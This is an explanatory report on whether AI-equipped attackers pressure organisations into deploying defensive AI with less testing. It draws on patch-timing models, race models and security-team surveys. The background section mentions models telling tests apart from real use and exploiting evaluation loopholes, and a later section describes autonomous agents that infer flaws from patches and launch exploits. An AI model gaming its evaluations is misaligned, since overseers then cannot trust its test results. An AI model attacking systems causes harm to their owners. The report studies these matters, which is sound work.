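# Do AI-enabled attackers push defenders to deploy AI with less testing?

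## The question and the background

A company's security chief can buy an AI tool that might stop an attack today, but nobody has tested it on the company's own computers. If the chief installs it immediately, it may block a break-in. It may also mistake an old in-house program for an intruder and shut down the payroll server. Six weeks of testing would probably reveal that mistake, but would leave the company without the tool's protection in the meantime.

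Buyers of security software have long had to weigh quick deployment against thorough testing. The choice has become more pressing because attackers now have AI too. An AI-enabled attacker is a person or group that uses AI to find weaknesses, write attack code or deceive people, and defenders are often advised to respond with AI of their own. *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, an opinion piece in TechRadar, calls for "equally agentic defenses", meaning AI agents that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. Defensive adoption pressure is the push to adopt a protective tool quickly because the threat it counters is growing. This pressure may lead organisations to test less, which may leave them worse off. But a firm can adopt a tool quickly and still test it, and a firm that skips tests can end up better off if the attack it feared was really coming.

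Governments face a similar problem with AI in general, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

### What defensive AI does

Defensive AI is any AI system that finds or blocks attacks, or repairs the flaws that attackers could exploit. The most basic tools sort alerts. A large network produces far more warnings than its staff can read, so these tools pick out the ones a human should see. More advanced tools investigate by gathering the records around a suspicious login, working out which machines the same account touched, and writing up the case. Others go further and lock an account or cut an infected machine off from the network. Still others look for flaws in a firm's software before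 attackers do, and write the repairs, known as patches.

Some buyers want their security tools to act against attacks. Someone at a small business wrote on the Substack blog profserious that the firm was seeking quotes for a managed service because it would now rather pay its supplier to resolve attacks than "assign us homework". The British government has similar but larger plans for its Cyber Shield project, in which agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a human, Computer Weekly reported.

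A security tool's errors can do more harm when it acts without supervision. A false positive is a harmless event or file that the tool treats as an attack. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company's computers record a million events a day, that ten of them belong to a real attack, and that the tool wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. It then raises about a thousand false alarms and at most ten true ones, so roughly 99 alarms in 100 are false, although the tool judges 99.9% of harmless events correctly. If the tool only passes alarms to an analyst, the false ones waste working hours, but if it isolates a machine at every alarm, it could disconnect a thousand working machines in a day.

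Attackers do not have this problem to the same degree. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained the difference in September 2026, and Martin (2026) summarised his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal because the exploit (the code that takes advantage of a flaw) either works or fails, and a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often has no such signal, and it works on live systems, where it can cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. For example, a patch can take down the VPN that staff use to connect from home, or a firewall rule can break a business function. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also lists the need for reliability, along with heavier bureaucracy, among the disadvantages of defence.

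The NCSC suggests judging any automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A tool that summarises threat reports for analysts does well on all five, while one that can disconnect any server in a hospital does badly on most, even if its error rate is lower. Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh and be accountable for each defensive action, and that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on. The NCSC is nevertheless helping to build Cyber Shield, and plans to publish a research agenda on the unsolved parts.

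### How a firm normally vets a security tool

Pre-deployment vetting is the testing and review that a tool must pass before a firm puts it to real use. Practice varies, but a careful buyer follows roughly the sequence below, and each step catches faults that the earlier ones tend to miss.

The vendor tests first, on standard machines and against a library of known attacks. This catches obvious faults, such as a tool that crashes, misses known malware or slows down every computer it runs on. But a vendor cannot reproduce each customer's network, which may include a twenty-year-old accounting package or undocumented scripts. A good laboratory result is also weaker evidence for an AI tool than for ordinary software, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Bengio and colleagues note.

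The buyer then runs a trial on its own data, usually stored logs that include a few past incidents whose outcomes the staff already know. The trial reveals false positives specific to the firm. For example, a nightly backup program reads and rewrites thousands of files in a row, which looks much like ransomware. The trial also reveals weaknesses that an average score hides. CyberScoop reported that in a 2025 contest for automatically finding and repairing software flaws, the teams' systems patched 11 previously unknown flaws in Java code and none in C code. Models have become much stronger since then, but a buyer whose critical systems run on C would still want to see separate results for C.

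The tool then runs alongside the old system on live traffic, where it records what it would have done but cannot act. This can reveal problems that tests on stored logs cannot, such as the tool falling behind when everyone logs in on Monday morning or reaching the right verdict twenty minutes too late. It also reveals attacks that the old system catches and the new one misses.

The firm then stages the rollout, releasing the tool to a few machines or users first and widening the release only if nothing goes wrong. This is the first time the tool acts on anything, so it is the first chance to see what its actions break. A repair might clash with a driver, or the tool might isolate a machine that looks idle but runs the door locks. If the first stage covers twenty machines, the damage is limited to those machines.

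Monitoring continues after the full release because some faults are rare or slow to appear. Some may appear only when the finance department closes its books at the end of the year. The error rate can also change when the vendor replaces the underlying model, and attackers can learn over time what the tool ignores.

Rollback, which means returning to the previous version, can limit how long a fault lasts, but it does not catch faults. It can also fail, because a computer that cannot start after a bad update cannot download the fix. A careful firm therefore rehearses the rollback before it needs one.

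### Less testing, later testing, different testing

A bank that cut its trial period from six weeks to one may have tested less, as most people would probably assume, but there are two other possible explanations.

A firm tests less when it drops or shortens a step without replacing it, so faults that the step would have caught go unfound until they do harm. It tests later when it switches the tool on and does the checking while the tool is in use. The total amount of testing may be unchanged, but less of it happens before deployment, and customers or staff bear the faults that a trial would have contained. It tests differently when it gets the same assurance by another method. For example, replaying a year of logs in an afternoon may reveal more than watching six weeks of live traffic. A firm may also install the tool on the first day with permission only to advise, and let it act once it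 has a track record. That firm has adopted quickly without exposing itself to the worst errors.

Speed alone is therefore weak evidence of reduced testing. A survey question about whether a company has sped up its AI purchases may not distinguish the three kinds of firm. Studies also need a baseline, because some firms skip steps even in quiet times. If a firm has never run trials, AI-enabled attackers don't explain why it ran none in 2026.

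### The claim in four links

The full claim, that AI-enabled attackers push defenders into deploying undertested AI and that defenders lose by it, is a chain:

1. The growing threat creates defensive adoption pressure.
2. That pressure leads organisations to cut their vetting.
3. The missing tests cause failures that the tests would have prevented.
4. Those failures cost more than waiting would have cost.

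Each link can break while the others hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that defenders are under pressure. Officials have urged banks to use AI in their defence and have shortened deadlines for installing patches. But some of the pressure comes from vendors. At the RSA Conference, a large security trade fair, in March 2026, they pitched AI for every security problem imaginable, according to Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Kevin Mandia told Otto that the coming year or two would be "a perfect storm for offense". He may well be right, but he runs a company that sells AI security. If firms hurry to deploy AI because of sales talk, or because their competitors have it, attackers are more an excuse for the haste than the cause of it.

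It is harder to document whether this pressure leads to less testing, since firms rarely disclose which tests they skipped. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts and state that the gap between AI adoption and AI security readiness "continues to widen". This is informed opinion about how well organisations protect AI systems. It does not measure how much testing they skip, and it leaves open whether attackers are the reason. Several of the contributors also work for firms that sell AI testing or monitoring. The paper declares this interest, and RAND, the research institute involved, asked independent reviewers to take it into account.

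To tie a failure to a missing test, someone has to show which test would have caught the fault and that the firm would have run it if it had not hurried. A bad outcome after a hurried release does not show this, because well-tested tools fail too. Usually only a detailed investigation can establish both points.

Whether waiting is worse than deploying an untested agent depends on what the firm would do in the meantime. Waiting looks reckless if the network would otherwise be undefended, but it may do very little harm if the firm would spend those six weeks on ordinary security work. Chismon told organisations not to rely on agentic defence yet, but to keep improving their security in the traditional way rather than sit waiting for it.

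### What AI has changed for attackers by late 2026

Attackers have gained speed and reach, and their costs have fallen. In April 2026 a model for the first time completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two models had, without human help, completed an attack on a much harder one, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so a member of the public would get less out of them. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing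 GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attack by that model on fully hardened targets.

Real attacks have followed. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found a server on which an unknown operator had left a set of AI agents that could work without human input. The agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, inferred which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit for that flaw and ran it.

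That method matters for testing because the attackers used the patch itself to work out how to exploit the flaw. Time to exploit is the time between a software flaw becoming public and attackers using it. A firm that tests a patch for two weeks before installing it is relying on that time being longer than two weeks. Attacks on flaws that have no patch yet, known as zero-days, have also become more common. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025.

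*Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that AI has also cut the time attackers need once inside a network to minutes. This is the best argument for letting a defensive tool act alone, because an analyst who needs an hour to approve each step will approve it too late. Outside help may also be unavailable. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend in November when the specialist firms that clean up after attacks had no capacity left.

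When the NCSC issued its warning in September, it noted that attacks had not risen in step with the record number of patches. By 24 November it was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, that the attackers' tools were noisy and so easy to detect for now, and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For most firms, the cheapest response to AI-enabled attackers in late 2026 may therefore involve no new AI, which would make it easier to take the time to test a new tool properly. This holds only while attacks stay easy to detect, and the NCSC expects that they may not.

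### Why compare medicine and war

Defensive AI that acts by itself is too new to have a long record of consequences. In medicine and war, which do have long records, institutions facing a growing threat have released protective products on limited evidence, and investigators later worked out what the missing tests would have shown.

The medical cases center on the emergency use authorization, a US permission to use a medical product in an emergency on less evidence than full approval requires. The military cases center on operational testing, in which typical users test a system in realistic conditions rather than in a laboratory, and on the waiver, a formal decision that a required test or rule need not be met in a given case. The security chief's choice has informal counterparts to all three: provisional use, a trial on the firm's own network, and a decision to skip that trial.

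Software differs from vaccines in one way that favours early release and another that favours caution. A vendor can withdraw a faulty version within minutes, which is impossible with an injection. But a vaccine reaches people over weeks, so doctors can notice a side effect after the first thousand doses and stop. A security update can reach every customer within an hour and fail everywhere at once, as happened in July 2024 when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. A staged rollout exposes customers to an update gradually, as vaccination does, so skipping it is risky.

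Evidence also generalizes less well across computer networks than across patients. Human bodies are similar enough that a medical trial in one city is informative about patients in the next, but two companies may have almost no software in common. Different people usually make the decision, too. In the older cases, a regulator or defence ministry made one documented decision for a whole country, whereas thousands of security chiefs decide separately, often without recording which tests they skipped. The older cases are therefore better evidence of how institutions behave under threat, including whether they later run the tests they postponed, than of how much damage an undertested security tool will do.

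## Models of when to deploy before testing is finished

### Waiting for other people to find the faults

Before AI tools, system administrators faced a smaller version of the security chief's choice whenever a vendor released a patch. A bad patch could break the server, but delaying a patch left a publicly known flaw open to attackers. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) modeled this choice with two curves in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. The risk that a patch has an unreported fault falls over time as other users install it and report problems, while the risk of a break-in through the unpatched flaw rises as attack scripts spread. Their rule is to install the patch on the first day when the expected cost of a bad patch is no higher than the expected cost of a break-in.

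To draw the falling curve, Beattie and colleagues went through 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Of these, 24 had no patch to judge. Vendors later revised or withdrew the patches for 20 of the other 112, or 18%. Half of the bad patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days because a few took far longer, in one case 500 days. The curve bent at about 10 days and again at about 30, so they suggested patching at one of those two points.

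Beattie and colleagues never drew the rising curve of attack risk, because many victims had not reported break-ins and nobody knew how many machines were exposed. Each administrator therefore had to estimate the local risk. The two bends in the patch-risk curve rest on only 20 bad patches, and Beattie and colleagues acknowledged that a larger sample might not show them. Their rule is also an approximation, because the two risks need not be equal on the day when expected loss is lowest. On that day, waiting a little longer would remove exactly as much patch risk as it adds attack risk.

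The suggested waiting times are now out of date. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can turn a patch into a working exploit within hours, so a ten-day wait to patch a server that faces the internet would be hard to justify. But waiting still makes sense for updates that fix no security flaw, since attackers sometimes hide malicious code in a new release. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside code a program relies on, now holds non-security updates back for at least three days. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten attacks that used malicious releases, and eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

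Waiting works only if someone else deploys first. Beattie and colleagues noted in a footnote that their advice to wait would be much less effective if everyone followed it, and *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes the same complaint about cooldowns, the modern version of that advice.

### The cost of one more day of testing

A firm that buys defensive AI learns less from other buyers, whose networks run different software, so it has to find many of the faults with its own tests. The expected cost of testing for t days is

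C(t) = a·t + p·F·exp(−k·t)

Here a is the loss per day from attacks that the tool would have prevented, p is the chance that the untested tool has a serious fault, F is the loss that fault would cause in use, and k is the speed of testing. With the exponential term, each day of testing removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. At k = 0.1 a day, that proportion is nearly a tenth, so the risk halves about once a week.

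Software engineers have used these factors for decades. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) sets out Goel and Okumoto's model of when to release a program. In the model, each fault has a constant rate of detection, and the developer weighs the cost of testing and delay against the higher cost of fixing faults after release. At the extremes, the developer should not test at all if testing or delay is expensive enough, and nobody should use the program if faults during use are expensive enough compared with its usefulness.

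To find the best t, compare the cost and benefit of one more day. The day costs a. It reduces the expected fault loss by k·p·F·exp(−k·t), which gets smaller as testing goes on because fewer faults are left to find. The firm should stop when this saving has fallen to a, which gives

t = (1/k)·ln(k·p·F/a)

If a is larger than k·p·F from the start, the formula gives a negative number and the best t is zero.

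In an example with invented numbers, a tool has a 10% chance (p = 0.1) of a serious fault that would cost the firm $50 million (F), and the testing speed is k = 0.1 a day.

| Case | a (per day) | k | F | Best t | Remaining fault risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat | $50,000 | 0.1 | $50m | 23 days | 1% | $1.7m |
| Greater threat | $250,000 | 0.1 | $50m | 7 days | 5% | $4.2m |
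| Greater threat, faster testing | $250,000 | 0.2 | $50m | 7 days | 2.5% | $3.0m |
| Greater threat, outsiders' losses counted | $250,000 | 0.1 | $100m | 14 days | 2.5% | $6.0m |

When the daily attack loss rises from $50,000 to $250,000, the firm should cut its testing from 23 days to 7 and accept five times the fault risk. If it still tested for 23 days, its expected cost would be $6.3 million, compared with $5 million if it skipped the tests altogether.

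Some shortening is therefore rational, and a firm erodes its vetting only when it shortens the tests beyond the best t. A firm that faced the greater threat and tested for two days would go too far, with a fault risk of 8% and an expected cost of $4.6 million. This is about $0.4 million above the minimum, and any length between four and ten days comes within $0.15 million of that minimum. Small misjudgements therefore cost little, but they are hard to detect from outside. An outsider who learns that a bank cut its trial from 23 days to 5 cannot tell whether the bank judged well without knowing roughly what it stood to lose each day and what a failure would cost.

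It is easy to overestimate a, because a covers only the losses that this tool would prevent. A firm under heavy attack can still have a small a if the tool would stop few of those attacks, or if ordinary measures would stop them too. Established good practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen, so for a firm that follows it, a may have risen much less than the number of attacks.

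A firm can also lower a, the cost of each further day of testing, by letting the tool only advise at first. If its warnings prevent four fifths of the $250,000 daily loss, each further day costs only $50,000, and the best test length goes back to 23 days.

In the table, doubling the speed of testing (k) leaves the best test length at seven days but halves the remaining risk. Landolt and colleagues used a more elaborate model, a game in which the defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. When they varied the speed of each step, patch testing and patch writing had the largest effect on how often attacks succeeded. But they took the speeds from estimates by a panel of language models playing security experts. The defender in this game also cannot ship an untested patch, and a bad patch does no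 harm, so the game can show the value of faster testing but not whether a defender in a hurry should test less.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the race between patching and exploitation. The main delay in the model is getting patches onto machines, which takes much longer than writing them, so even writing patches instantly would do little to reduce the share of systems that attackers can exploit.

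### What the formula leaves out

The firm does not know p. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that accident rates are often well known for mature technologies but unknown for those still in development. One example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow pattern around the rotors that later caused a crash, killing 19 people in April 2000. The tests were meant to measure a risk that nobody yet knew, and Scharre does not think the Pentagon had foreseen such crashes and judged the aircraft worth them.

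An error in a firm's estimate of p changes the best length of testing by a predictable amount. At k = 0.1, the firm should test for seven days longer than planned if p is twice its estimate, and 23 days longer if p is ten times its estimate. The firm can use test results to correct the estimate, because a tool that shows three serious faults in its first week is probably worse than the firm assumed. A firm that sticks to a fixed end date doesn't use this information to decide when to stop testing.

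The formula also treats faults as accidents, but attackers look for them on purpose. A weakness that would surface by chance once in ten years may therefore do damage within a month of the tool's release. A security tool often has permission to read every file and disconnect any machine, and an attacker who takes control of it can do the same. The tool then adds to the attack losses it was meant to reduce, and a test against typical traffic would not reveal this risk.

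Some faults won't show up in any test the firm can run. Suppose that half of the initial 10% risk comes from such faults. Each day of testing then removes half as much risk as before, and at a daily attack loss of $250,000 the best length of testing falls from seven days to zero. The tool is no safer, but a day of testing is no longer worth the attack losses during the delay. The firm would do better to reduce F, for example by limiting what the tool may do without approval or by rehearsing how to switch it off. It might also decide not to use the tool at all. With these numbers, the tool would have to run for 20 days before the attacks it prevented made up for the expected cost of its faults.

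### Harm to outsiders

Even a firm that calculates perfectly will test too little if other people bear some of the cost of its failures. In the last row of the table, a failure costs outsiders another $50 million, perhaps because customers cannot pay their bills or patients miss their appointments. Testing for 14 days is then best for society, but a firm that counts only its own losses still stops after seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem a market failure and adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

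But breaches harm outsiders too. Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that when attackers steal a company's customer records, the company is rarely liable for what its customers lose. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does from both attacks and tool failures, a and F both double, and the best testing period for society is seven days, the same as the firm would choose for itself. If only the attacks harm outsiders, only a doubles, and society would be better off if the firm did not test at all.

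Harm to outsiders is therefore a reason for longer testing only where outsiders would bear a larger share of the harm from a failed tool than from the attacks it prevents. A hospital or a payment network probably meets this condition, because many people depend on its systems staying up. A shop that holds millions of card numbers and could trade for a day without its computers probably does not. The case for longer testing looks clearest for a security vendor that sends an update to thousands of customers, since a faulty update causes outages on the customers' machines and the vendor may pay for only part of the damage.

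### Blame inside the firm

The person who decides when to deploy may weigh the costs differently from the firm. Adam Shostack, one of Beattie's co-authors, said in a talk on patching that companies rate their IT departments on uptime and their security departments on break-ins, and that "huge fights" follow. A security chief who expects to lose the job over a breach, while the IT department takes the blame for an outage, will put too much weight on a and too little on F. This bias need not be large to change the decision. At a daily attack loss of $250,000, a security chief who feels only half the cost of a failure would choose not to test at all, even though seven days of testing would be best for the firm.

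Blame can also cause too much delay. In 2002, Beattie and colleagues thought that administrators tended to put off patches because the downsides of installing one were obvious, while the downsides of not installing it were hard to estimate. If AI-enabled attackers make breaches more frequent and more visible, people may be blamed more for delay and so deploy sooner. In a firm that used to test for too long, this would bring testing time closer to the best t.

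### Rivalry

Competitors can push each other into cutting tests that each would rather keep. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. With probability s, the winner's AI works and the winner gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, from 0 (it does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

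Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it, where e is the enmity between teams, so the gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which it would do one time in n anyway, so the loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e·n), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose complete safety.

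More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms watch each other over time and can slow down in response, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

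A company that defends its own network is in a different position from these teams. The race model has no attackers, and the only disadvantage of going slowly is that another team may finish first. A bank loses little when another bank installs a better security tool, and may even gain if the two exchange payments, but it loses a great deal when its own tool shuts down its cash machines. In Armstrong's terms, its enmity is close to zero, and the model predicts full precautions. With enmity at its maximum (e = 1), a team loses no more by causing a disaster than by coming second, so the model can seriously understate how much defenders care about their own failures.

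Fudenberg and Koh's results support this reply. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable outcomes, and when the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable. In a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop as long as the rival stops too. They may still race until disaster strikes if each doubts that the other would stop, or learns it too late.

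Haste is also weak evidence of a real race. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that many people may be building AI very fast without speed being the best selfish strategy for any of them. Security chiefs who hurry because other firms are hurrying may also be wrong that speed serves their own interests best.

Race models fit vendors better. A security company that spends another month testing may lose a contract to one that did not, and the customer may be unable to tell the two products apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on AI developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release to test more.

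The race model may fit armed forces even better, since a military that comes second can lose a war. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned that pursuing technological superiority does not by itself make a country secure. Superior weapons may deter attacks, but complex new systems bring more accidents and opportunities for sabotage. Rivals soon copy the technology, often with lower safety standards, and one country's accidents can harm others. Danzig thought that nobody could reliably estimate these risks, and that keeping humans in the loop offered little and declining protection. His remedies include designing systems for quick recovery from failure, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and working with opponents to reduce the risks on both sides.

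Scharre also worries that militaries will skip tests because they believe they are in a race, but adds that they have strong reasons to want robust weapons, because their troops depend on them. A slow bureaucracy doesn't guarantee careful testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Pressure to cut tests can also come from sources other than an enemy. The manager of the V-22 programme attributed the missing tests to a funding deadline.

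## What surveys of security teams show

In the models, a firm that faces more attacks should shorten its testing, but only up to a point. Surveys of security staff are the most direct evidence of what firms do. They suggest that AI has spread quickly through security work and that many teams check it in ways that would miss serious faults. But most firms still hold back from using agents that act on their own.

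### Wide but shallow use

The most detailed survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), comes from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. It covered 536 security and IT practitioners and, in a separate questionnaire, 57 senior leaders. The share of practitioners whose organisation actively uses AI in its security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. All 536 practitioners worked for organisations that were adopting AI or planning to, so 78% is probably too high for firms in general.

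The survey also has commercial interests behind it. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Fortinet and Wiz. Bromiley also works for a security company, which the survey report gives as Prophet Security and the SANS website gives as LimaCharlie. News of fast adoption helps sell AI tools, and news of failures helps sell products that supervise AI.

Much of the use is light. Among the organisations that use AI, 21% are still experimenting and 33% have deployed it but could do without it. Another 27% have built it into daily operations, 11% would be in serious trouble if it failed, and 7% let it run with very little oversight. That last group is about one in twenty of the whole sample. The most common tools are general assistants, with Microsoft Copilot at 53% and ChatGPT at 42%. Generative AI is most often used to analyse logs, explain threats and write code.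 An analyst who asks a chatbot what an alert means counts as a user, but a wrong answer does little harm if the analyst checks it.

39% of practitioners said their organisation uses generative AI for security work informally, with no policy, almost as many as the 41% with a strict policy. Informal use often goes unvetted for a reason unrelated to attackers. Anyone can open a chatbot in a minute, so there may never be a deployment decision at which somebody could ask for a test first.

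### Mistakes that teams notice

In 2026, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Their main complaints were false positives, trouble with new kinds of attack, and hallucination (confident but wrong output).

This rise need not mean that the tools got worse or that firms tested them less. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor, thinks teams are finally running AI on a large enough scale for its flaws to show. The figures fit his explanation if both complaint percentages cover all respondents, because the share of users with complaints then fell from 90% in 2025 (45 of every 50) to 81% in 2026 (63 of every 78). If the percentages cover only users, that share rose. Bromiley doesn't say which group they cover.

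SANS also asked how many times in the past 12 months an AI security tool had led the team in the wrong direction. Of the respondents, 32% answered never, 23% one to five times, 20% six to ten times, 13% 11 to 20 times, and 9% more than 20 times. These counts mean little without knowing how much guidance the tools gave each team, since 20 mistakes would be an excellent record over 20,000 alerts but a terrible one over 100. The counts also give the same weight to a mistake that wasted an hour as to one that led a team to ignore a break-in.

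Teams can also report mistakes only if they caught them. A team that rechecks the AI's work will find more errors than one that accepts it, so some of those who answered "never" may not have looked. The same caution applies to *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which reports that over three quarters of security professionals said their AI scanners had missed critical flaws. They could know this only because something else, perhaps a human tester, had found the flaws. Experiments in which the researchers know the right answers measure error rates better.

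### How teams check AI that is already running

When SANS asked practitioners how they validate AI, 52% named periodic reviews, 49% post-mortems, 41% running the AI in parallel with older systems, and 29% comparison with industry benchmarks. Periodic reviews usually start once a tool is in use, and post-mortems happen only after an incident. Parallel running is the closest of these to a trial before a tool is allowed to act, but SANS did not ask whether teams do it before or after that point. If respondents named every method they use, at most 41% held such a trial.

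The larger gap is in what teams measure. Teams most often track time and money saved (45%) and reductions in false alerts (41%). Fewer track precision (37%), the share of alarms that are real, or recall (25%), the share of real attacks the tool catches. Only 17% formally track the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events the tool flags.

The 17% is less worrying than it looks, because precision gives much of the same information. In the earlier example of a million events a day, only about 1% of alarms were real, so a team tracking only precision would soon notice the problem. Recall has no such substitute, because a missed attack produces no alert for anyone to review. A tool that flagged almost nothing could do well on time saved, false alerts and even precision. To measure recall, a team has to stage attacks or replay old ones and count how many the tool catches. That is a lot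 of work, which may be why so few teams do it.

Some teams seem to use AI for work they don't fully trust it to do. Automated incident response is a common use, at 39%, but only 30% of practitioners are confident that AI can confirm a real threat without human involvement. The risk depends on how many of those teams have a person approve each response, which SANS did not ask.

When SANS asked practitioners for recommended practices, 52% chose rigorous testing across scenarios before full deployment. They did not say which tests their own firms had skipped or what went wrong as a result. Their answers therefore don't fully support Bromiley's conclusion that, by their own practitioners' account, organisations are now suffering because they deployed AI fast, without first working out what it was for or how it reaches its decisions.

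### Checks before deployment

The most encouraging survey result on vetting comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consulting firm Accenture. The share of surveyed organisations that reported having a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% to 64% in a year. That 64% includes 40% that said they review tools periodically and 24% that said they review them once. Another 29% had no process, and 7% did not know.

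If growing threats were making organisations abandon their checks across the board, this share should have fallen. But the question covers every AI tool an organisation buys, including customer chatbots and software that screens job applicants. It is also about security, such as whether a tool could leak data, and a secure defensive tool may still shut down the payroll server. A "yes" shows that a process exists, but the process could be a two-week trial or a form the vendor fills in.

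The two surveys also reached different people. The 2026 edition had 804 qualified respondents, while the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321. Chance alone would not produce a 27-point jump in samples of this size, but a change in who answered could account for part of it. The newer survey closed on 1 October 2025, so it doesn't cover what organisations did after attackers' AI became much stronger in 2026.

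About two thirds of the Forum's 804 respondents were senior executives, who may rate their firm's procedures more highly than their staff do. In the SANS survey, 50% of leaders said that their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. The survey included only 57 leaders, so their figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The practitioners' 36% is close to the previous year's 35%, so the large rise in the Forum's survey may mostly reflect procedures too modest to count as a formal programme.

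Even so, the older figure of 37% is out of date. Gekker and colleagues cited it in July 2026 as evidence of a widening gap between adoption and security, six months after the Forum published the newer figure of 64%.

SANS found that 69% of organisations now run AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers, up from 57%. But 47% of the same group trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27%. Bromiley suspects that many assessments are form-filling. The rise in trust without audits is the closest thing to evidence of declining vetting in the SANS data, but SANS did not ask whether attackers contributed to it.

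Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports a US study by the consulting firm EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. A single bypass was enough to count, so the figure does not show whether this is routine. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports a study by the software company Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a review of permissions. This check is basic because an agent with too much access can expose files that its users should not see. Both studies concern AI in general, where the usual reason to hurry is commercial. They show that organisations skip checks on AI, sometimes to save time, but not that fear of attack makes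 them do it.

### The case that defenders move too slowly

Many people in the industry worry instead that defenders are deploying AI too slowly. They argue that attackers already use agents while most defenders are still discussing them, and that each month of delay does more harm than a few faulty tools would.

Few security teams had deployed agents when the attacks of 2026 began. Oxford Economics surveyed 650 chief information security officers in July and August 2025 for *The CISO Report* (2026), published by Splunk, a security software company owned by Cisco. Only 6% were using agents, and 39% were exploring them. Splunk also reports that around one in five use agents for specific jobs such as containing an attack. That is compatible with the 6% figure if the 6% refers to full deployment, as ITPro reads it in *CISOs are keen on agentic AI, but they’re not going all-in yet*.

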